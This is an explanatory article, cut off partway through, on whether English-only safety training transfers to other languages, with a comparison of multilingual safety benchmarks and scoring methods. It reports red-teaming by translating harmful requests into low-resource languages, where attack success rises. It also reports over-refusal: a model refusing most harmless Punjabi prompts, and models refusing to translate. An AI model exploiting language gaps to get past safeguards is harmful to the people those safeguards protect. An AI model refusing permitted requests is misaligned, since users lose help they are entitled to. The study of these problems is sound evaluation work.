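# Cross-lingual transfer of safety behavior trained on English-only labels

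## What does it mean to train safety in English only?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon or for a message meant to harass someone. Most of the training examples for this are in English. But the models answer in dozens of languages, so their safety in Bengali or Hausa depends partly on cross-lingual transfer, which occurs when a behavior trained in one language also appears in a language it wasn't trained in.

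English-only safety training uses examples or preferences written only in English to teach a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise avoid harm. Only the last stages of training are English-only. By then the model has already been trained on text in many languages, which is why people expect that the safety behavior might transfer to them.

### From raw text to refusals

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage does not reward refusals. Most of the text is English, but it usually includes other languages. OpenAI did not filter the text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, by language, and 93% of the words were English, according to *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021). Among the other languages, *All Languages Matter*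 (2023) puts French at 1.82%, German at 1.47%, Hindi at 0.01% and Bengali below that.

Few developers publish the language mix of their newer models' training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it by having several open-weight models (models anyone can download) each write 100,000 passages without a prompt, then measuring the mix of languages in the output. The estimated mixes were far more English than Common Crawl, the public web archive, which is about 40% English. For Llama 2, whose developer did disclose the mix, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the true one at 0.77 and 0.80 in two model sizes. These correlations are good evidence for the order of the languages but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

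A pretrained model continues text, and it takes further training to turn it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three stages OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. In supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted their rankings. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. Labelers can teach the model to refuse by writing refusals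 in the first stage or ranking them above harmful answers in the second.

Many of the experiments on transfer use a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning can collapse into one step of ordinary training on pairs of answers, one marked better. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For a single pair, training reduces this quantity:

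$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)
$$

Here *x* is the request, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives it, so each fraction measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of that answer. The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The full loss averages over all pairs, and the pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on training. In safety data, the preferred answer to a harmful request is typically a refusal.

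### Why the labels are in English

Safety labels are mostly in English partly because of who writes the prompts and who judges the answers. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and a language classifier marked about 96% of them as English. According to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the true figure may be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. The roughly 40 contractors who labeled the data were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI generally told them to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they didn't know. A company that wanted proper labels in forty languages would need to recruit and check a group of labelers for each one.

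Safety research also focuses mostly on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics and discarded the 28% unrelated to safety. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% didn't state which language they studied, while every paper on other languages did.

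These figures count papers, not training labels, and the papers come from one family of venues that the surveyors chose because they expected more linguistic variety there than elsewhere. The survey also gives a more direct figure for commercial models. Among 24 leading models with published system reports, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Some of the other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

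Languages with the fewest labels also tend to have the least text. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes by the number of labeled datasets in two large catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabeled text. The top class has seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. Russian and Korean are one class down, Indonesian is below them, and Zulu is below that. The bottom class has 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no usable text.

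A language's place on that scale is only a rough guide to how much of it a given model was trained on. Bengali falls in the middle of the scale but made up less than 0.01% of GPT-3's training text. Models' competence also varies by language. On a set of school mathematics problems translated from English, Takase and Honda found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved 78.8% in English, 54.0% in Bengali and 54.8% in Swahili. This complicates any claim about safety in such languages, because a model's failure to refuse a request may simply result from poor comprehension.

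### The InstructGPT puzzle

The expectation that English training might be enough goes back to Ouyang and colleagues, who noticed in passing that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, although these made up a tiny minority of its fine-tuning data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The researchers took this as a hint that training could produce the desired behavior on inputs that people "did not directly supervise".

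This evidence was only suggestive. The team picked the prompts to illustrate the behavior, did not measure it, and noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The few percent of the training data that wasn't English also included prompts in at least 20 other languages, including French, so a small amount of direct supervision may have helped.

Still, the effect looked real, and Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, later wrote on Twitter that the team did not know the cause and wished someone would find it. His puzzlement surprised some readers, who saw following instructions as the same task in any language and so expected a model that learned it in English to do it in German. GPT-3 already knew German, so in their view fine-tuning only had to change what the model did with a request after understanding it. In one version of this account, fine-tuning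 mostly changes the parts of the model that handle meaning in a form common to all languages, while other parts continue to convert German into that form and back.

The objection to the car comparison is that changing a car's color leaves the pedals the same, while changing the language changes how the instruction is encoded. A model would follow no instructions in some encodings, such as an obscure cipher, so something must link the German encoding to the English one. Calling both "the same task" does not identify that link. Defenders can answer that pretraining built it, as the model's ability to translate shows. That is probably right as far as it goes, but it does not explain how pretraining builds such links or how strong they are for a language that makes up 0.01% of the text. It also leaves open whether fine-tuning acts on the machinery the languages share or on something closer to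 the surface form of English. One can therefore fully expect safety behavior to transfer without knowing the mechanism.

The frog story shows that compliance carried over in InstructGPT, but it doesn't show whether refusal would. Refusal is nearly the opposite behavior, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they mostly followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm. If compliance transfers well and refusal transfers badly, English training would make a model more useful to a Hausa speaker without making it more careful, and the model would give better answers to harmful requests in Hausa than it did before.

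### A rule or a habit

With English-only labels, every request and answer in the DPO formula is in English. The loss has no term for a request in Hausa, so any change in how the model responds to one is a side effect of training on English. The people supervising the training check only the model's behavior in English and hope it carries over to other languages.

This kind of hope also interests alignment researchers more broadly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves when they can give only "incomplete or flawed training labels". They fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weak ones. A strong model might imitate its supervisor, including its errors, or the labels might draw out something the model already knew from pretraining, so that it could outperform the supervisor. On standard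 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to safety training.

English safety labels are incomplete in a different way, since they may all be correct but cover only English. The closer parallel is a variant that Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization, where a supervisor labels the easy cases reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabeled. In both settings, the hope is that the model has already learned the concept in pretraining and that a few labels are enough to elicit it.

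The model may have learned a general rule to refuse dangerous requests in any language, or it may have learned to refuse in response to certain English words and phrasings but not their Hausa equivalents. Both possibilities fit the English training data equally well, and a test in English cannot tell them apart. Real models can fall between these extremes, with a rule that works in French but less well in Somali. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in the languages it studied connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English, though its evidence is correlational.

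How well English-only training transfers may also depend on the safety behavior. In their survey, Yong and colleagues list as an open problem why training against toxic or biased text transfers well between languages while refusal training does not. Even a rule that transferred perfectly would reflect an English-speaking labeler's sense of what counts as harm. The survey gives the example of "banana", which in parts of Southeast Asia is an insult for people of Asian descent whom the speaker considers too Westernized. A model could miss this insult even if it applied its English standards consistently in every language.

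### Measuring how much carries over

If a model gives fewer harmful answers in Swahili after English training, something transferred, but the drop alone doesn't show how much improvement was possible. To address the same problem, Burns and colleagues defined the "performance gap recovered" as the improvement from weak labels divided by the improvement from correct labels, both measured from the weak supervisor's own score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same ratio.

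A similar fraction works for languages. Call it the recovered share: the safety gain from English-only training in a language, divided by the gain from training that includes that language. The usual measure of safety here is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. Writing *A* for that rate, measured on requests in one particular language:

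$$
\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{English only}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{language included}}}
$$

The *A* labeled "before" is for the model before safety training. The other two are for copies of that model, one trained only on English labels and the other on data that includes the language in question. A value of 1 means that English labels helped as much as labels in the language itself, and 0 means that they didn't help. The value is negative if English training made the model less safe in that language, and it can exceed 1 if the added data was poor.

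The two training runs being compared should use the same method and the same amount of data. Otherwise, the fraction mixes the effect of language with the effects of those differences. When neither kind of safety training changes the attack success rate much, the denominator is close to zero, and a few answers can change the fraction substantially. A model with a high fraction can still be unsafe, since English labels may recover nearly all of a small gain. The attack success rate also counts only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

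## How is a multilingual safety test put together?

To calculate a recovered share in Swahili, a tester needs harmful requests in Swahili. Two early multilingual collections appeared in 2023. MultiJail contains 315 English requests translated into nine other languages. XSafety, the test from *All Languages Matter*, has about 28,000 items in ten languages, according to *BabelSafe* (2026). Later test builders have also had to choose which requests to use, which languages to cover and which system to test, and each choice affects what a score means.

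### The source requests

Most multilingual safety tests start from a set of English prompts. ALERT, for example, has about 15,000 English prompts covering 32 kinds of risk. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) translated it into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The resulting test, M-ALERT, has about 75,000 prompts, 15,000 in each of the five languages.

The mix of risks in a test affects a model's overall safety score. When Friedrich and colleagues left out the prompts about cannabis and propaganda, scores rose by around 2%. When they left out the prompts about hate, where models usually do well, scores fell by more than 2%. A tester in a country where cannabis is legal might have good reason to drop that category. Overall scores from tests with different mixes of risks are therefore hard to compare, even in a single language.

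Public English prompts may also have been in the models' training data. Friedrich and colleagues point out that ALERT had been public for more than six months and that large developers openly used it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an association of AI developers, adds that translated tests can inherit this contamination, which is harder to detect outside English. Contamination could bias research on transfer in particular, because a model trained on the English originals would look safer in English than it is, and its gap with other languages would look too large.

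### The languages

Friedrich and colleagues chose M-ALERT's languages because good translation systems exist for them and judge models work well in them. Judge models are language models that label other models' answers as safe or harmful. The team preferred precise comparisons in a few languages to rough ones in many. But English, French, German and Spanish are all in the top class of Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, so M-ALERT can't show how models behave in a language with few resources, such as Hausa.

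Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 tests from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them about safety and 10 about general language ability. Only 7 of the 27 safety tests focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability tests. Researchers evidently know how to collect material in these languages but have rarely done so for safety. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali are among the languages best covered by native writers, because institutions have invested specifically in them. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent.

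A test can also cover a language but leave out the ways people use it. Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety tests made no allowance for dialects or for mixing languages within a sentence. Three did so systematically, and two of those were built for Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, an English-based creole. This count is less certain than the others because it depends on a scoring scheme that one author applied to all 37 tests. When the second author rescored 12 of them, dialect coverage was among the items on which the two agreed least. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores.

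Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests tiers: full testing for a set of priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages when testing for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can pick any language, including one that few people use with the product.

### Machines and people as translators

A translated prompt keeps the meaning and references of the English original. The general-purpose language models that Friedrich and colleagues tried as translators often wrote in the wrong language or answered the prompt instead of translating it. Safety training can also make models refuse to translate. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of 440 prompts that the researchers translated with Google Translate because language models refused so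 often. Native speakers then reviewed the translations and rewrote them where necessary. Mustafa and Wu mention an earlier test whose builders found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and changed other parts without flagging the changes.

For M-ALERT, three dedicated translation systems each translated every prompt, and COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, picked the best version. The team dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no version scored above 0.5 on COMET's scale of 0 to 1. A second quality program and human raters then checked the results. The raters' average score on a sample was 0.95 out of 1, up from 0.93 in a first round that used only one family of translation systems, and the second program's scores also rose slightly. These gains are better evidence of improvement than the rise in COMET's own scores, which were bound to go up because COMET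 chose the translations.

Other teams combine several checks. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used automatic quality scores for 650 prompts per language and had native speakers rate 50 per language for naturalness and faithfulness to the English. It also used back-translation to check whether judging answers in the original language had biased the results.

An average over hundreds of prompts can remain reliable despite a few translation errors, but a claim about one prompt or one small category may not. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 61 model configurations on MultiJail. They separated general causes of unsafe answers, such as a weak model, a hard request or a hard language, from the extra difficulty of a particular request in a particular language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra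 difficulty. Yet severe mistranslations were behind some of the most extreme cases, even though *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that native speakers had verified MultiJail's prompts.

Small differences between languages are also unreliable. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a Llama model in five languages besides English, then kept only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed. This changed the rate of unsafe answers in a language by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the rates ranged only from 6.7% to 10.7%, so a shift of that size could change which language looks worst.

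The recovered share is partly protected against bad translation. Suppose a tenth of the Swahili requests are so garbled that no model answers them harmfully, but are otherwise typical. The attack success rate then falls by a tenth of its value for all three copies of the model, so the recovered share doesn't change. In a direct comparison with English, the garbled requests would make the model look safer in Swahili than it is.

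### What translation loses

Even a careful translation can change how a request works. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Translation?* with 280 English prompts. Half came from a collection of adversarial prompts, whose effect depends partly on the wording and structure of the English. The other half described real-world harms such as fraud and misinformation more plainly. Software translated all the prompts into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati, and students fluent in each language corrected the results.

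Attack success averaged 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati across three models. The rise was steeper for adversarial prompts than for plain ones. Shukla and colleagues conclude that models recognize the meaning of a harmful request across languages better than they recognize its form.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. The plainer prompts came from a benchmark for models that also take images. The researchers report that these prompts contributed little to the measured rates and mostly led models to give made-up or misdirected answers. The two halves may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to translation.

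Many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, one model responded to a harmful request in Kannada with a remark about the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka, the Indian state where most Kannada speakers live. By Shukla and colleagues' averages, 56% of the answers in English fell outside both groups, the same as in Gujarati and more than in Hindi. They nevertheless write that English had far fewer such answers, and they treat them as a sign that safety breaks down outside English.

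Translated prompts also tend to sound formal. Mustafa and Wu describe IndoSafety, an Indonesian safety test. On this test, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers far more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Translated tests also miss harms that have no English version, because there is no English prompt to translate. For reasons like these, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* treats results from machine-translated prompts as a lower bound on the risk.

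### Starting from the local culture

The alternative is a localized prompt, which a tester writes or rewrites around the groups, places, events or idioms of the target culture. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 5,500 such prompts for ten country-language pairs, covering countries such as France, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A language model with web search proposed local topics and drafted requests, and another model filtered them. Then two native speakers for each country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, discarded the bad ones and ranked the rest.

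The two members of each pair agreed on whether an item was valid at least 92.7% of the time. Their agreement on the ranking was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the pairs could reliably spot bad items, but another pair might well have chosen a different final set.

Part of the test consists of everyday tasks with a hidden cultural misstep that the model should point out. For example, a user might plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they are associated with death, or to write name tags in red ink in South Korea, or to throw away bread in Türkiye. A translator working from English requests would be unlikely to produce such tasks.

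The rest are adversarial requests, 450 for each country. Half of the topics are the same for every country and half are specific to one, but even requests on a shared topic differ in local details. A model may therefore score worse in Korean than in French because the Korean requests are harder. Choi and colleagues kept only adversarial prompts that had already succeeded against another model, so the attack success rates are high by design and can't be compared with M-ALERT's.

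Such a test can still be used to measure the recovered share, which compares copies of one model on the same requests in one language. That comparison doesn't require English versions of the requests, but testing whether a model is less safe in Korean than in English does.

Cost is the main obstacle to more tests of this kind. In their review, Mustafa and Wu describe one project that paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts in 28 languages, and another, on African languages, that needed more than 20 institutions. Native authors can also be unrepresentative of their language's speakers. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts by 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors were from Egypt.

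Of the 37 tests in the review, 25 mixed native, translated and machine-generated text, while native speakers wrote all the material for 8. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also describes a move from pure translation toward such mixtures, with LinguaSafe as an example. LinguaSafe covers 12 languages, and its builders combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and human correction. According to Mustafa and Wu, this cut the Bengali translation error rate from 71% to 12%.

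### A worked case: MSafeTemp

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tried to combine the control of a translated test with the local detail of a native one. Their collection, MSafeTemp, released in October 2026, has one part for training and one for testing. The test expands 200 requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark of harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. They left out HarmBench's copyright requests and those that come with extra context, because the harm in these doesn't come from the wording of the request alone.

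First, a language model replaces each of the few words that make a request harmful with a labeled blank. The rest of the sentence is called the frame. Treated the same way, a harmless sentence like "Write a notice asking neighbors to bring cake to the summer party" would become "Write a notice asking [group] to bring [food] to [event]."

Separating the frame from the words that fill its blanks is useful because language models often refuse to translate or adapt a harmful request, but a frame with blanks is not harmful in itself. The separation also lets the tester change those words while keeping the frame nearly the same.

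The generating model translates the frame and leaves the labels on the blanks in English. A judge model from a different developer checks that the translation keeps the meaning and the blanks, and the generating model repairs only the passages that fail. It also writes two paraphrases of each frame, so every request has three frames in each language. Then it fills in the blanks in three ways:

- **Translated version.** General terms in the target language fill the blanks. In the party example, a French version might simply mention neighbors and a cake.
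- **Localized version.** At least one blank gets something specific to the culture. The French notice might mention a *galette des rois*, the cake that people in France share at Epiphany. The names come from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organizations, events and institutions for each language.
- **Harmless version.** Innocent terms replace the harmful ones. The fills in MSafeTemp include a prop knife, a chess opening and a natural fertilizer.

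Each frame gets up to five translated versions, so each request has at most 15 versions per language, for a maximum of 180,000 in total. About 173,700 of these passed the final checks. The test also has 33,280 harmless prompts and 9,463 localized ones.

With these versions, a tester can change one thing at a time. Comparing the English prompts with the translated ones shows the effect of language, and comparing translated with localized prompts in the same language shows the effect of local references. The harmless prompts show whether a model responds to what a request is about or only to how it sounds. If a model refuses the request about the prop knife as well as the one about the real weapon, it has not distinguished between them, and its low attack success rate is weaker evidence that it recognizes harmful requests.

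Few tests allow that last comparison. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of their 27 safety tests systematically measured over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues also separate harmless prompts that a model can answer in full from those where a good answer would still hold some details back. They count refusals only on the 29,598 prompts in the first group, where a refusal is clearly a mistake.

The control is not perfect. In many languages, inserting a word into a blank produces bad grammar because the surrounding words must also change, as with Zulu noun-class prefixes, Korean case particles and Slavic case endings. The generating model therefore writes every sentence in full, and it may also rephrase the frame of localized prompts. This rephrasing could cause a difference between translated and localized prompts, so the team ran a separate comparison with the wording held fixed.

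Selection is a bigger problem for comparisons of simple averages. Only 27% of the HarmBench frames had a blank that a local name could sensibly fill, so the localized prompts cover a different mix of harms from the translated ones. A fair comparison uses only frames that have both versions. Neuwinger and colleagues describe localized fills only for harmful requests, so when a model refuses a localized prompt, a tester can't easily tell whether the harm or just the mention of a sensitive local group caused the refusal.

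The collection's size can mislead because all 216,486 prompts derive from the same 200 requests. Testing a thousand versions of one request makes the results depend less on its exact wording, but it doesn't add a new kind of harm. Each prompt also keeps the harm category of its English original, although the researchers acknowledge that a local name can make a request more serious than that category suggests.

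### What the human raters thought

Language models did nearly all of this work, including most of the checking. The researchers reviewed the cultural cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. To find out whether people agreed with the results, they prepared a questionnaire for each of the 60 languages, with 20 prompts labeled harmful and 20 labeled harmless. They recruited unpaid volunteers who were native or fluent speakers and worked in AI safety, content moderation or similar fields.

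They received 15 completed questionnaires in 11 languages, or 600 judgments of 440 different prompts. The raters found the prompts natural (4.43 out of 5 on average) and culturally fitting (4.46), with lower marks for Greek and French. Their verdicts on the labels were more mixed:

| Label on the prompt | Judgments | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 91.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
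| Harmless | 300 | 65.3% | 19.0% | 15.7% |

The raters mostly agreed with the harmful labels, but the harmless labels are a problem for measuring over-refusal. Some raters felt that a toned-down or fictional version of a harmful request was still harmful, and a model that refuses such a prompt may be right. If every label the raters rejected was wrong, a model with perfect judgment would refuse 19% of the prompts labeled harmless in this sample. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore warn that their test may overstate over-refusal.

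The endorsement rate also varied by language. Raters endorsed 158 of 160 labels in English and German, but only 311 of 440 (71%) in the other nine languages combined. The labels may be worse in those languages, or the raters may have been stricter. It is impossible to tell which with only one or two raters per language, and the two Ukrainian raters gave the same verdict on only 27 of 40 prompts. Ten of the 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese. Nobody rated the Hausa, Yoruba or Zulu prompts, which most need checking.

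M-ALERT, XL-SafetyBench and the test part of MSafeTemp suit different comparisons:

| | M-ALERT | XL-SafetyBench | MSafeTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15,000 English prompts | Topics from each country | 200 English requests |
| Coverage | 5 languages | 10 country-language pairs | 60 languages |
| Prompts | About 75,000 | 5,500 | 216,486 |
| Human role | Rated a sample of translations | Two native speakers per country selected topics and requests | Rated 440 prompts in 11 languages |
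| Best suited to comparing | Languages | Models within one country | Languages, local references, harmful and harmless requests |

### The model or the product

The last choice is whether to send the requests to the model alone or to the finished product. A commercial chatbot is usually more than a language model. Separate filters may screen the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether safety weakens outside English because of the model, the filters or both, and it recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Otherwise a developer who finds a failure in Telugu won't know which part to fix.

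In Shukla and colleagues' Indian-language study, the model sometimes wrote a harmful answer that an outside filter then blocked. A test of the product would count these cases as safe because the user was protected, but a test of the model alone would count them as failures.

Filters can also work much worse in some languages than in others. Mustafa and Wu cite a test from Singapore in which WildGuard, a model that detects harmful content, had an F1 score of 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines how much of the harmful content a filter catches with how often the content it flags is harmful. Even in well-resourced languages, extra safeguards don't guarantee a safer product. On M-ALERT, Google's Gemini 2.0, available only through a service with additional safeguards, did slightly worse in all five languages than Gemma 2, a small Google model that the researchers ran without any.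 The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the safeguards.

Testing the model without filters is the better way to study transfer, because English-only safety training changes the model, while a filter may have been trained separately in other languages. Researchers can run open-weight models without filters, but they can reach most leading commercial models only through the developer's service, where they may not know which filters are active. A good score in Bengali could then come from a filter trained on Bengali, even if no safety behavior transferred from English.

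## How are answers scored, and when does the score mislead?

Most researchers use a judge model to sort the tested model's answers. Besides the attack success rate and over-refusal, they may report the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the tested model declines, and language consistency, which is the share of answers in the same language as the request.

A low attack success rate doesn't imply a high refusal rate, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. On the Hindi prompts of XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues found that Param2-17B, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the adversarial requests and refused only 3.1%. Sarvam-105B, another Indian model, gave harmful answers to 34.7% and refused 63.7%. Param2's lower attack success rate makes it look safer, but nearly all of its remaining answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

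A high refusal rate can be just as misleading, because the model may also refuse harmless requests. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, a version of the small model Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts.

### Refusing and failing to understand

An early attempt to separate refusal from incomprehension came from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They translated harmful English prompts by machine into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into three groups. "Harmless" meant that the model recognized the malicious intent and refused, "harmful" meant an on-topic answer with harmful content, and "irrelevant" meant nonsense or a failure to recognize the instruction. From the counts they calculated two rates:

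$$
\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}
\qquad
\text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}
$$

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it is not the attack success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives the attack success rate.

In Hausa, GPT-4 had a following rate of 76%, which means that 24 of every 100 answers were irrelevant. Its harmful rate was 32%, but that is a share of the 76 relevant answers only. Out of all 100 answers, about 24 were harmful and the remaining 52 or so were refusals.

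In the high-resource languages, the harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and the following rate was at least 98%, so it makes little difference whether harmful answers are counted as a share of all answers or only of those that followed the request. In low-resource languages, the choice can change the ranking. Among GPT-4's answers that followed the request, 26% were harmful in Armenian and 28% in Kamba, a Kenyan language. But GPT-4 followed 82% of the Armenian requests and only 65% of the Kamba ones, so harmful answers made up about 21% of all answers in Armenian and 18% in Kamba.

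These figures are now out of date, and they were rough even in 2024. GPT-4 graded its own answers using only machine translations of them, so a sensible answer in Kamba could have been marked irrelevant because the translation was garbled. The paper's introduction also gives a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80% for low-resource languages, but the nine languages in its results average 30% and 74%.

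The attack success rate measures how often users receive harmful answers across all requests, while the harmful rate covers only requests the model appears to understand. The harmful rate is better suited to studying transfer, because the attack success rate also changes with comprehension. Suppose a model understands half of the Hausa requests and answers 40% of those harmfully, for an attack success rate of 20%. If training in Hausa raises its comprehension to 90% and leaves its willingness to refuse unchanged, the attack success rate rises to 36%. A recovered share calculated from these attack success rates would count the improvement in comprehension as a loss of safety.

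Choi and colleagues report a second number alongside the attack success rate. Their judge model makes four yes-or-no judgments about each answer: whether it contains harmful information, whether it gives any help at all, whether the harm is specific to the country, and whether the answer is relevant. Any help counts as a successful attack, even a partial or indirect hint. The judge sorts the remaining answers by relevance. An answer that recognizes the intent and refuses is "ideal safe", and an irrelevant or incoherent one is "neutral safe".

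| Model | Language | Harmful | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | French | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Param2-17B | Hindi | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | Hindi | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |
| EXAONE-236B | Korean | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% |

CroissantLLM, which has only 1.3 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 8%, far better than the 34.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the French prompts. But most of CroissantLLM's answers had nothing to do with the request. The researchers also excluded 100 of its 450 answers, mainly because the prompts were too long for the model to read. Counting all 100 as successful attacks would raise its rate to about 28%.

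Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety". Across 27 models built for particular countries, the shares of harmful and irrelevant answers had a correlation of -0.81. Part of this correlation is automatic, since an answer cannot be counted as both. The general knowledge test is stronger evidence, because CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, a Turkish model with a similarly low attack success rate, scored near chance on it. The leading global models gave almost no irrelevant answers, so the problem mostly affects weaker models.

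The distinction between refusals and irrelevant answers is the least tested part of this scheme. Native speakers checked 700 of the judge's labels and agreed with 82.9%, but they marked answers only as safe or unsafe, and irrelevant answers counted as safe. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for the attack success rates than for that distinction.

Some models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested models that can fetch a web page before answering. They used an automated audit to classify the non-harmful answers from four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, when the models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. The audit classified 40.0% of these answers as genuine refusals and another 51.5% as either citing language difficulties or being too generic, confused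 or incoherent to use.

Llama 3.2 3B, one of the four models, fetched the page for 64.2% of the harmful requests in English and 98.0% in Swahili. When it fetched the page, it gave a harmful answer 40.0% of the time in English and 10.8% in Swahili. The model was more likely to start a harmful task in Swahili but less able to finish it.

A third approach is to count failed answers against the model. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests safety in ten African languages. Its judge labels answers "incidental non-assistance" if they are harmless only because they are incoherent, incomplete or off-topic, and doesn't count them as safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for safety in the African languages and 76.0 in English. Its language-quality scores were 8.4 and 74.1. Because failed answers lower the safety score too, the low score doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's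 answers were harmful.

A garbled reply in Hausa would lower the attack success rate, be excluded from the harmful rate, and lower an AfriGuard safety score. Results from the three schemes cannot be compared unless the researchers also publish the underlying counts.

### How often people disagree with the judge

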